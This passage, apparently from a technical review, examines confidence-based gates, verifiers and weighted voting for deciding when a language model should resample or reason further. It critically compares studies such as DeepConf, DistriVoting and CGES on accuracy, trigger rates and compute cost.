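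The guidance looks more useful in a round-by-round comparison. Both versions of the selector started with the same 141 right selections. With guidance, the selector gained seven in the first round and had 150 in the third. Without guidance, it had a net loss in the first round and had 143 in the third. The gap is seven problems here but three in the other comparison, where the selector without guidance made 147 right selections. Tang and colleagues compare the ups and downs of the selector without guidance to a random walk, which would mean that the size of the gap depends partly on the round in which the comparison stops.

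They also plot perplexity against correctness and report a clear separation, with right selections mostly at lower perplexities. They give no AUROC, threshold or trigger rate (the share of questions on which high perplexity caused another round). The paper's pseudocode has no trigger. It runs every round for every question and includes the perplexities in the selector's prompt. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they tested whether a model chooses better when it can see its earlier perplexities, which would provide little evidence about whether high perplexity is a good reason to try again.

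The selector finds right answers better than chance. On the full set of 2,158 problems, OpenPangu produced exactly one right candidate for 276, and the selector picked it 119 times, or 43%, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the selector can search the web and run code to check each candidate, so this result is not evidence for perplexity. The system takes about 1.5 times as long as a single pass, but the increase in computation is probably much larger because five paths run at the same time.

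### Confidence in a partly filled solution

A gate can also act before an answer is complete. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in blanks anywhere in an answer instead of writing from left to right. This lets a system erase part of a solution and retry it, which is useful for logic puzzles and work schedules, where one wrong entry can make the rest impossible to complete.

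Their score is the average, over all remaining blanks, of the probability of the most likely entry:

mean confidence = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxᵥ *p*ᵢ(*v*)

Here *m* is the number of blanks and *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability the model assigns entry *v* at blank *i*. If three blanks remain and their most likely entries have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, mean confidence is 0.7.

Jeon and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 logic-grid puzzles and tested it on 500 new ones. Mean confidence was higher throughout in runs that ended in a correct solution than in runs that failed. In individual successful runs, confidence rose smoothly towards 1, while in failed runs it often dropped after a wrong entry. The researchers also sorted runs on 400 factory-scheduling problems into fifths by average confidence, and each higher fifth had a larger share of optimal schedules.

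A mathematical bound in the paper partly explains this. If the model's probabilities are accurate, high mean confidence limits how much worse a typical completion can be than the best one still available. The limit is proportional to the number of blanks, so at a given confidence it is tightest late in a run. But if an early entry is wrong, even the best completion still available may break a rule, so high confidence near the end does not prove that the solution is valid.

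The full method uses mean confidence to guide search, revision and intervention. It solved 90.4% of a harder set of logic puzzles and found optimal schedules for 80.2% of the factory problems. Both results were better than those from standard decoding with the same trained model. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model of the same size that writes from left to right, solved 35.0% of the harder puzzles with a wide search. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much each use of confidence contributes. A program can also check a finished schedule against the rules, so a developer could use the program to accept or reject schedules and use confidence only to decide where to search.

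### Detecting a mistake without predicting a wrong answer

A trigger can detect a problem very well and still be a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), the trigger is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The researchers wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 versions in which an earlier step had a planted error, such as a result ten times too large. They trained the probe to tell corrupted problems from clean ones, then ran it while the model worked.

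In all five set-ups, with models of three to eight billion parameters, the probe detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. Goel and colleagues then tested whether, among the corrupted problems alone, the probe could predict which errors would spoil the final answer. They counted an answer as spoiled only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. The probe responds about as strongly to errors the model recovers from as to errors that spoil its answer.

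Goel and colleagues tried three responses to an alarm. One adds an instruction to recheck the work. Another discards the previous step and has the model write it again. The third, called branch-and-pick, draws several versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

Rewriting the previous step made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. It also cut the share of corrupted problems that set off the probe from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. So the new step often removed what the probe had detected, but that was often not what had made the final answer wrong. Accuracy rose by 37.5 points on problems with unit errors and fell by 18.2 points on those where a percentage was taken of the wrong base, but each figure comes from only 9 to 16 examples.

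Branch-and-pick had a net gain on all three models with complete results. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, while on Qwen2.5-3B it made one right answer wrong. Even the Llama result, the cleanest of the three, is weak evidence of a benefit, because four changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.125. Given how often the probe fired, branch-and-pick made inference take roughly ten times as much compute.

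The study also varied the threshold for branch-and-pick. A high probe score signals an error, so a lower threshold triggers branch-and-pick more often.

| Threshold | How Goel and colleagues set it |
|---|---|
| Conservative | At the 99th percentile of scores for clean problems |
| Balanced | Where the share of corrupted problems flagged exceeds the share of clean ones flagged by the most |
| Loose | At 0.7 times the balanced threshold |

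They combined each threshold with one, two, four or eight versions of the next step. They report that looser thresholds and more versions correct more wrong answers but also turn more right answers wrong.

The conservative and balanced thresholds were nearly the same because the clean and corrupted scores barely overlap, unlike in the earlier bell-curve example. A threshold at the edge of one group is therefore also close to the best dividing line. The balanced threshold already flagged at least 96% of corrupted problems, so a looser one can catch few more, and most of the additional problems it flags will probably be clean.

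### A near-perfect score that changed no outcomes

The arithmetic probe detected planted errors instead of wrong answers. In one of Sethi's experiments, the score separated successes from failures almost perfectly, but the gate still made no difference.

Sethi's verifier starts from the model's most likely answer or action. It then gives the same model three rewordings of the prompt and measures how many produce the same result. If fewer than half agree, the system replaces the original with a random draw. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, used this verifier on 30 household tasks in MiniHouse, a simple text environment. Average agreement during a run had an AUROC of 0.990 for telling successful runs from failed ones. There were 11 successes and 19 failures, so this AUROC is equivalent to ranking about two of the 209 success-failure pairs in the wrong order.

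The model succeeded on the same 11 tasks with and without the verifier, but the verifier raised the number of model calls per task from 5.9 to 26.9. Two other controllers based on agreement had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.94. They also changed no outcomes, and they used 2.5 and 3.3 times as many calls. When Sethi ran each task three times, the verifier and the plain model succeeded on the same 33 of 90 runs, and the verifier used 4.3 times as many calls.

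The verifier may still have an effect. The 30 tasks include only 26 different set-ups, and seeing no change in 26 cases is compatible with an average effect of up to about 11 percentage points. Sethi also did not record how often the gate fired in these runs, so it may have fired rarely, or it may have fired often and replaced bad actions with equally bad ones. A developer could fix the first problem by moving the threshold, but fixing the other would take a better second attempt.

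Sethi's score averages agreement over a whole run, which may also explain part of its high AUROC. If a model becomes less consistent after it has gone wrong, the average will separate failures from successes well, but some of the evidence will arrive too late for another attempt to help. A developer using such a score as a trigger should measure its AUROC at the step where the system would have to decide whether to try again.

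### Gates that never fired

In a later experiment with a larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Sethi recorded every replacement on 60 GSM8K problems and 60 MiniHouse tasks. Two of the policies used the verifier, one with heavily altered prompts and one with light rewording. A third, the online selector, switched between agreement across rewordings and agreement across random samples.

| Policy | GSM8K success | GSM8K answers replaced | MiniHouse success | MiniHouse runs with a replacement | MiniHouse calls per run |
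|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 93.3% | – | 86.7% | – | 6.3 |
| Verifier, heavy changes | 95.0% | 0 of 60 | 91.7% | 13 of 60 | 24.9 |
| Verifier, light rewording | 95.0% | 0 of 60 | 90.0% | 4 of 60 | 25.5 |
| Online selector | 95.0% | 0 of 60 | 91.7% | 8 of 60 | 18.8 |
| Vote among four draws | 93.3% | – | 91.7% | – | 25.3 |
| Two draws, and up to four if they disagree | 95.0% | – | 93.3% | – | 13.9 |

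On GSM8K, all three policies with a verifier solved one more problem than the single attempt, the same one each time, although none of them had replaced an answer. When Sethi sent the service identical requests with the randomness setting at zero, only this problem got different answers. Each policy had made its own first call, so the apparent gain came from variation in the service's answers and not from any gate.

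Sethi recommends that every study of a gate publish its trigger rate, which prevents this mistake. The number of decisions also matters, because a gate that fires on 1% of decisions has a 55% chance of not firing once in 60. Zero replacements in 60 decisions are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as almost 5%. The GSM8K results therefore do not show that the gates can never fire, or what would happen if they did.

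On MiniHouse, the verifiers replaced between 1.3% and 4.3% of decisions. Together, the three verifier policies solved three tasks that the single attempt had failed, and none of them failed a task it had solved. But the policies that drew several actions and took the most common one solved the same three tasks and two more. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the verifiers add anything to a vote.

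The policy in the last row had the best MiniHouse result, recovering four tasks and harming none. Sethi counts it among the policies that need no confidence signal, but it uses agreement to decide whether to draw more, so it is a simple gate for further sampling. It used 2.2 times as many calls as a single attempt, compared with 4.1 times for the fixed vote among four draws. The saving in calls is clear, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Sethi's interval for that gain runs from 1.7 to 13.3 percentage points, which excludes zero, while an exact paired test on four changes in one direction gives a p-value of 0.125.

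### Too few errors to correct

Even if the verifiers had fired on GSM8K, they would have had only four errors to correct among the 60 problems, and a paired test needs at least six changes in the same direction to reach significance. Sethi calls the number of initial errors the error budget. On MiniHouse the single attempt failed eight times, so a gate could have passed the test there, but only by correcting at least six of those failures.

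Sethi also calculated how likely a 60-task experiment is to detect a real improvement.

| True improvement | Chance of detecting it with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 157 |
| 10 points | 56% | 78 |
| 15 points | 90% | 52 |

With a base accuracy of 93.3%, the two larger improvements are impossible, because only 6.7 points remain. An experiment on an accurate model therefore needs more problems or harder ones. Suppose a gate corrects half of the errors and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. At the GSM8K error rate, 180 problems would produce six corrections on average, but the chance of getting fewer than six would still be over 40%.

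The small number of errors also limits the ranking results. Sethi compared several scores on the same 60 GSM8K answers, four of which were wrong. Agreement with three random samples had an AUROC of 0.75 (interval 0.50 to 1.00), and the average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.82 (interval 0.48 to 1.00). These results don't show which score is better, or even that either is better than chance.

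For this comparison, Sethi also collected a replacement for every answer, whether or not a gate would have triggered one. The samples fully agreed with 58 of the 60 answers. Since four answers were wrong and 56 were right, an AUROC of 0.75 is possible only if the other two answers were both wrong. The gate therefore flagged two of the four errors and no right answers, and the replacements corrected one of the two. All three samples repeated the remaining two wrong answers, so agreement could not be used to distinguish those errors from right answers.

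Results are also sensitive to ties when few answers are sampled per problem. On another set of 50 GSM8K problems, Sethi found that counting ties properly raised the AUROC of agreement among four samples from 0.870 to 0.919. With eight samples, the increase was smaller, from 0.926 to 0.945.

Ties affected selective accuracy too. The 30 answers with the highest four-sample agreement appeared to be 100% correct, but the cut-off fell inside a group of eight answers with the same score, so the result depended on their order in the file. The expected accuracy is 99.2% if the tied answers are ordered randomly, and an unlucky order gives 96.7%.

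### Reasoning only after a low-confidence answer

A much larger experiment, reported in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), measured ranking, triggering and correction together. A model first answered each question directly. If its confidence was low, a gate triggered a new answer with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before answering. The researchers had both kinds of answer to about 10,000 questions from seven datasets, so they could calculate what any gate would have done. GPT-OSS-20B got about 46% of its direct answers wrong, which left more than 4,000 errors for a gate to catch, compared with four in the earlier experiment.

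They compared each gate with a random gate and a perfect gate, or oracle. A random gate with trigger rate *r* has an expected accuracy of (1 − *r*) times the direct accuracy plus *r* times the accuracy with reasoning. The oracle triggers reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues set each threshold on a tenth of the questions, choosing the one that used the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of the accuracy from reasoning on every question. They then applied it to the remaining questions and repeated the process with 100 random splits. The table shows the confidence score that reduced reasoning the most for each model. The margin is the difference in probability between the model's two most likely predictions, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. The figures for random gates come from the formula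 above.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Score used by the gate | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Trigger rate | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy with the gate | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Random gate, same trigger rate | 71.7% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Random gate, same number of tokens | 76.4% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
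| Perfect gate, trigger rate | 46% | 32% | 42% |
| Perfect gate, accuracy | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

All three gates beat random triggering, but the advantage was smaller when the random gate saved the same number of tokens than when it fired equally often. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gate was 7.4 points more accurate than a random gate that fired equally often. The GPT-OSS-20B gate skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens that reasoning adds, probably because the questions it skipped were easy and would have needed little reasoning. A random gate that saves the same number of tokens can reason on more questions, which reduces the advantage to 2.7 points. For the two Qwen3 models, the advantage falls from 3.2 to 2.1 points and from 1.3 to 0.8. The comparison by tokens is more useful to a developer who wants to save money.

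With GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning corrected a wrong direct answer on 29.9% of all questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues do not separately list how often reasoning spoiled a right answer, but subtracting the other outcomes gives about 4.5% of questions. For the two Qwen3 models, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 18.8% and 24.7% of questions and spoiled a right one on about 4% in each case. The gates skipped reasoning that would have corrected the answer on only about 1% of questions.

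These figures help explain why the gates triggered reasoning so often. When the GPT-OSS-20B gate did so, reasoning corrected about 72% of wrong answers and made about 17% of right ones wrong. By the earlier rule for replacing an answer, and ignoring the extra computation, another attempt is worthwhile whenever the direct answer has more than about a 19% chance of being wrong. A gate that protects accuracy therefore has to trigger reasoning on many questions whose direct answers are already right. For Qwen3-8B, the direct answer was right on 50.8% of the questions where the gate triggered reasoning.

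Much of the gain comes from using a better method for the second attempt, so even triggering that attempt at random raises accuracy. If the second attempt only resampled with the same method, random triggering would gain nothing on average. The results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore support using low confidence to switch to a stronger method, but they are much weaker evidence about plain resampling.

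The value of the gate also depended on the task. On several datasets, including StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about everyday facts, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could match the accuracy of reasoning on every question with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, direct answers were wrong so often that the gate could skip little reasoning. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing all the scores, so a deployed gate might save less.

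No single score worked for all three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the margin and perplexity beat a random gate at every trigger rate, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. On Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best score. The margin and perplexity beat random only at low trigger rates, because so many of their values fell in a narrow range, and the procedure for setting thresholds triggered reasoning on every question. A developer who chose the margin because it worked on GPT-OSS-20B would therefore not avoid any reasoning by using it on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-8B, no score beat random at all trigger rates.

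## Experiments with separate rules for choosing an answer and for sampling again

A gate that resamples uses one threshold to decide both whether to return an answer and whether to sample again. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) describes this design and an alternative, in which the system draws several answers and takes a vote weighted by confidence. No single answer has to pass a threshold, and low-scoring answers still count toward the vote. The system can then use a different rule to decide when to stop sampling.

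### Scoring the weakest part of a trace

A reasoning model writes a long working, called a trace, before it gives its final answer. Averaging confidence over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf, the method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduce, scores the weakest stretch instead. It starts with a confidence value for each token position *i*:

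*C*ᵢ = −(1/*k*) Σⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the *k* = 20 most likely tokens. Like self-certainty, *C*ᵢ is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. DeepConf averages *C*ᵢ over every window of 2,048 tokens and gives the trace the score of its lowest window:

lowest group confidence = min over windows G of (1/|G|) Σ_{*i* in G} *C*ᵢ

Suppose one trace has four equal stretches that score 18, 18, 12 and 18, and another scores 16.5 throughout. Both average 16.5, but the lowest stretch scores 12 in the first trace and 16.5 in the second.

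Fu and colleagues plotted scores for correct and incorrect traces on 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, with 4,096 traces per problem. They report that scores based on the weakest tenth of windows, or on the end of the trace, separate the two groups better than the average does. They support this only with histograms, which pool traces from different problems, and give no overlap or AUROC value.

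Their voting results better show the size of the improvement. Across 23 combinations of model and dataset, a majority vote among 512 traces was right 83.0% of the time on average. When only the highest-scoring tenth of traces voted, accuracy was 83.9% if traces were scored by their whole-trace average, 84.4% if by their lowest window, and 84.6% if by their last tenth. Scoring the first tenth gave 81.9%, probably because models begin by restating the problem and planning. The lowest window and the last tenth add less than a point over the whole-trace average, but the system can compute the lowest window while the model is still writing and stop a weak trace early.

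DeepConf uses separate rules for dropping a trace, choosing an answer and ending the sampling. For each new question, the model first writes 16 complete traces as a warm-up. The DeepConf-low version sets its threshold so the top 10% of warm-up traces pass, and DeepConf-high sets it so the top 90% pass. The model then writes more traces, and the system stops any trace as soon as its confidence over a window of tokens falls below the threshold. The surviving traces vote, with each vote weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer holds at least 95% of the total weight or the system reaches its trace limit.

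DeepConf sets its threshold from traces for the same question, so a hard question gets its own threshold. DeepConf therefore depends on how well the score separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which pooled AUROC barely measures.

DeepConf-low sets its threshold from the top 10% of 16 warm-up traces, which is only one or two traces, so chance affects it as much as a threshold set at the highest rejected score. A badly placed threshold does less harm here, because it changes how many traces vote and the user still gets an answer. With warm-ups of 8, 16 and 32 traces, accuracy was typically within one point of the same filter's accuracy on a full set of finished traces. The largest gap was 2.2 points, with a warm-up of eight.

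The table shows some of the results with a limit of 512 traces per problem. AIME is another mathematics competition. "Saved" is the reduction in tokens compared with a majority vote among 512 complete traces.

| Model and problems | Majority vote | DeepConf-high | Saved | DeepConf-low | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 24% | 77.6% | 64% |
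| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% | 28% | 78.1% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 56% | 89.5% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, but every run drew on the same stored traces for the same problems, so the averages provide little evidence of how results would vary on new problems.

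Much of the token saving comes from stopping early when the answers agree, which has little to do with confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the majority vote used 200 million tokens. DeepConf-high used 194 million when it wrote all 512 traces and 88 million when it could stop at 95% agreement. The same stopping rule took DeepConf-low from 140 million to 66 million. Accuracy did not change in either case. A plain majority vote with this rule would probably have saved a lot too, so a vote that always uses 512 traces is a weak baseline for token use. The accuracy gains are better evidence for the confidence score, since the stopping rule did not produce them.

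### Splitting the scores into two estimated groups

DeepConf keeps the same share of traces for every question, but the best share varies by benchmark. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried cutoffs at every percentage point for Qwen3-8B. The best cutoff kept the top 6% of traces on one benchmark and 96% on another.

DistriVoting estimates a score cutoff for each question from the scores alone. It draws a fixed number of traces, 128 in the main experiments, and fits two bell curves to their scores. It assumes that the curve with the higher mean contains the correct traces, and keeps the traces assigned to it. It then uses the discarded traces to pick an answer that is probably wrong, giving more weight to those with low scores. If the kept traces favor a different answer, the system removes any of them that gave the suspect answer and holds a final vote among the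 rest.

The two estimated groups correspond poorly to correct and incorrect traces. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, the split labeled 60.5% of traces accurately. Labeling every trace correct would have been more accurate, since 69.3% of them were correct. The published averages also imply that more than half of the discarded traces were correct.

The vote can still benefit as long as the kept group contains a larger share of correct traces than before. That share rose from 69.3% to 77.6% after the split, and to 80.4% after the system removed the suspect answers. Weighted-vote accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.6% with the split alone, and to 77.0% with the full method.

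On an easy question where every trace is correct, the method still fits two curves and discards some good traces, but this does not change the winner. A mismatch is harmful when a common wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The upper group then consists mostly of errors, while the right answer may be the most common answer among the discarded traces. The system would then treat the right answer as suspect and remove the few remaining traces that gave it. Different answers can also get nearly identical scores. In one HMMT 2025 example, the mean scores of the two most common answers differed by only 0.022.

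DistriVoting also needs many traces to estimate the curves. With eight traces per question, a weighted vote was right 73.2% of the time whether the system used the estimated split or kept the top half. With 256 traces, the vote was right 77.0% of the time with the split and 74.8% with the top half. A system designed to stop after two or three traces would gain nothing from DistriVoting.

### Adding up evidence for each answer

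A system can also avoid discarding anything. *CGES* (2025), short for Confidence-Guided Early Stopping, treats each sample as evidence about which candidate answer is right. If a question has *K* candidates and a sample gives one of them with confidence *C*, the odds of that candidate against each of the others are multiplied by:

*C*(*K* − 1) / (1 − *C*)

Sampling stops when the most probable candidate reaches a chosen probability γ.

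Suppose the Suez Canal question has four candidate years with equal starting probabilities. The model answers 1871 with a confidence of 0.55, then 1869 with 0.82, then 1869 again with 0.60.

| Sample | Confidence | Factor | Probability of 1869 | Probability of 1871 | Other two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1871 | 0.55 | 3.7 | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| 1869 | 0.82 | 13.7 | 71% | 19% | 10% |
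| 1869 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 92% | 5% | 3% |

The third row is calculated from the second by multiplying 15% by 13.7, keeping the other percentages the same, and rescaling them all to total 100%. With γ = 0.9, CGES stops after the third sample and returns 1869. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped after the second sample, because it doesn't count the earlier vote for 1871. It would also have rejected the third answer, which gives CGES enough evidence to stop.

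*CGES* proves that if confidence is calibrated and the paper's other assumptions hold, the returned answer has at most a 1 − γ chance of being wrong. No other rule using the same answers and confidences can do better at that point, or reach the same certainty with fewer samples.

These guarantees depend on a score's calibration as well as its ranking, while a gate depends only on the ranking. Squaring every score, for example, preserves the ranking but turns 0.82 into 0.67, which cuts the factor from 13.7 to about 6.2.

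When scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, CGES becomes a vote count. If every answer to a four-option question scores 0.7, each vote multiplies its answer's odds against any other option by 7, and two matching samples give their answer a probability of 94%. That is reasonable when the model's mistakes are spread across different answers, but the calculation treats samples as independent evidence. If the model has a fixed misconception and wrongly answers 1871 twice with a confidence of 0.82, CGES gives 1871 a probability of 98% and stops sampling.

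Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, try to reduce this problem. They group sampled answers by final result and ask the model how many distinct lines of reasoning led to each result. They then fine-tune the model to report lower confidence when many samples repeat the same reasoning. The adjustment is mild with their settings, since eight copies of one line of reasoning keep 81% of the combined score of eight distinct ones.

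Their sampling method, CAWS, stops when the same answer has led for the last ten samples and holds either at least 60% of the total weight or at least three times the runner-up's weight. If this doesn't happen within 64 samples, it returns the leading answer. Each sample's weight is a sigmoid of the model's confidence. For confidence scores between 0 and 1, the standard sigmoid gives weights from 0.50 to 0.73, so the most confident sample counts less than 1.5 times as much as the least confident. CAWS therefore works more like a majority vote with a stopping rule than like a confidence threshold.

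Shi and colleagues tested the whole method with three models on school mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They report that it kept or improved accuracy and cut the cost of inference by more than 70%.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) stops sampling when confidence in the leading answer is high enough compared with confidence in the runner-up. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes ReASC, which returns the first sample if its confidence clears a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, ReASC keeps sampling and adds up weighted evidence, which can still include the first answer. Rejecting a correct first answer therefore requires more samples but doesn't rule that answer out. The first threshold can still accept a wrong answer with high confidence, so the overlap between scores for right and wrong answers remains a problem at that step.

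### Acting differently on uncertain steps

Systems also respond differently to low confidence during reasoning. Some explore more at uncertain steps, for example by sampling from a wider range of tokens, because uncertainty may mean that several continuations are good. Others discard low-confidence outputs because uncertainty may mean that the model has made a mistake. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) argues that these practices interpret uncertainty in conflicting ways, and that a system should explore only where the alternatives are likely to be correct.

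It proposes "correctness-first" rules for choosing tokens. Greedy-Threshold picks the most likely token whenever that token's probability is below 0.3. If the probability is 0.25, for example, ordinary sampling would choose a different token three times out of four, while Greedy-Threshold always chooses the most likely one. Calibrated-TopK uses training questions to estimate how often tokens of each rank are correct at ten levels of confidence, and excludes ranks whose estimate is below 5%. These rules act on single tokens, before there is a finished answer to accept or reject. They still depend on the training estimates holding for new questions.

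The same conflict appears in how DeepConf handles hesitation. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply around repeated phrases such as "wait" and "think again", and they treat the drop as a reason to stop the trace. But a model may also write "wait" because it has just noticed an error. In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) keep the trace and, when confidence drops, prompt the model to look for errors and continue from a corrected version. On mathematics benchmarks including AIME 2025, they report significantly higher accuracy than advanced early-stopping methods with a similar amount of computation.

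Yang and colleagues built a similar trigger, SelfStepConf, which compares each reasoning step's confidence with a moving average of earlier steps. If confidence is well below that average and lower than in the previous step, the system inserts a phrase that makes the model reflect. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, this raised DistriVoting's average accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8% and its running time by 2.3%. On HMMT 2025, the accuracy gap between the upper and lower groups of traces widened from about 17 to 25 percentage points, so the score used in the later vote was more informative.

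SelfStepConf made single attempts more accurate, but the advantage faded when Yang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of many attempts was right. Reflection therefore seems to help the model answer correctly more often on questions it could already sometimes solve. To show that the gain comes from using confidence to trigger reflection, a developer would also need to compare SelfStepConf with the same number of reflections at random steps.

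Discarding a trace removes one vote, while reflecting on it can turn a right vote into a wrong one. As with replacing an answer, reflection helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. A trigger that selects answers more likely to be wrong improves that balance, but it again requires an informative score. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) uses the same balance to show that reflection also reduces the benefit of improving initial accuracy. Suppose reflection corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 20% of right answers wrong. If a better model raised initial accuracy by 10 points and these rates stayed the same, final accuracy would rise by only 5 points.

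### Weighting compared with cutting

One objection to all these methods is that they still need an informative score, because separate rules cannot add information that the score lacks. Resampling is also limited because a vote cannot select a right answer that the model never produces. Defenders can reply that when scores overlap, weighting answers by score loses less than a hard cutoff, because a low-scoring right answer still counts.

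An invented example shows when that reply holds. A question has two possible answers, and the model has written 512 traces. Scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.08. When right and wrong answers score differently, right answers average 0.80 and wrong ones 0.72. The gate accepts the first answer that scores at least 0.76. The last three columns give the chance that each system returns the right answer.

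| Traces with the right answer | Scores of right answers | Gate | Vote weighted by score | Vote among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Higher | 60% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 55% | Same as wrong ones | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| 60% | Lower | 40% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Weighting by the score hardly changes the vote, because an answer scored 0.80 counts only 11% more than one scored 0.72. Cutting changes it much more, raising the right answer's share of the votes from 40% to 80% in the first row and lowering it from 60% to 20% in the last. When the score is uninformative, cutting still does harm because it leaves only 51 votes to decide between closely matched answers. Weighting therefore does less harm than cutting when the score is uninformative or misleading, but it misses most of the gain when the score is good.

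Fu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Weighting votes by score, without a cut, gave average accuracies of 83.0% to 83.2% depending on the score, compared with 83.0% for a plain vote. A cut that kept only the top-scoring tenth of traces gave averages of 83.5% to 84.6%, excluding scores from the start of the trace. The cut changed individual results much more. With the whole-trace average as the score, it raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 84.3% on HMMT 2025 but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems. Weighting alone changed neither result by more than 0.3 points. Across all 23 combinations, the cut raised accuracy in 13 and lowered it in seven.

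Yang and colleagues compared more rules on shared sets of traces. The averages count each question equally, and about three fifths of the questions come from GPQA.

| Rule | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| Single highest-scoring trace | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Weighted vote, all traces | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Weighted vote, top half | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Weighted vote, upper estimated group | 76.6% | 75.8% |

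Returning the highest-scoring of 128 traces is similar to sampling until one passes a very strict threshold, and it barely beats a majority vote. Filtering out low-scoring traces with a moderate threshold and then voting on the rest does better than either. These systems seem to do better than a strict threshold because they keep enough traces for a vote, so one confident error cannot decide the answer.

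Both studies used weights proportional to raw confidence, so their results don't show that weighting in general is weak. Most traces in Fu and colleagues' histograms score between about 14 and 22, which makes the weights nearly equal. Taubenfeld and colleagues pass scores through a softmax, which makes the weights proportional to exp(*c*/*T*), where *c* is the score and *T* is a temperature chosen by the developer. A very high temperature gives a plain majority vote, while at a very low one the highest-scoring sample decides, so a low temperature carries much the same risks as a strict cut. Suppose three traces give one answer with a score of 16 and two give another with a score of 18. Raw weights favor the first answer by 48 to 36, but with *T* = 1, the second answer wins by about five to one.

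Shi and colleagues compared their method with a gate that accepts the first answer whose confidence exceeds 0.9. They report that their method consistently did better than the gate and their other baselines. But they used 0.9 for every model and dataset, and setting the threshold separately for each model, using graded answers, might have narrowed the difference.
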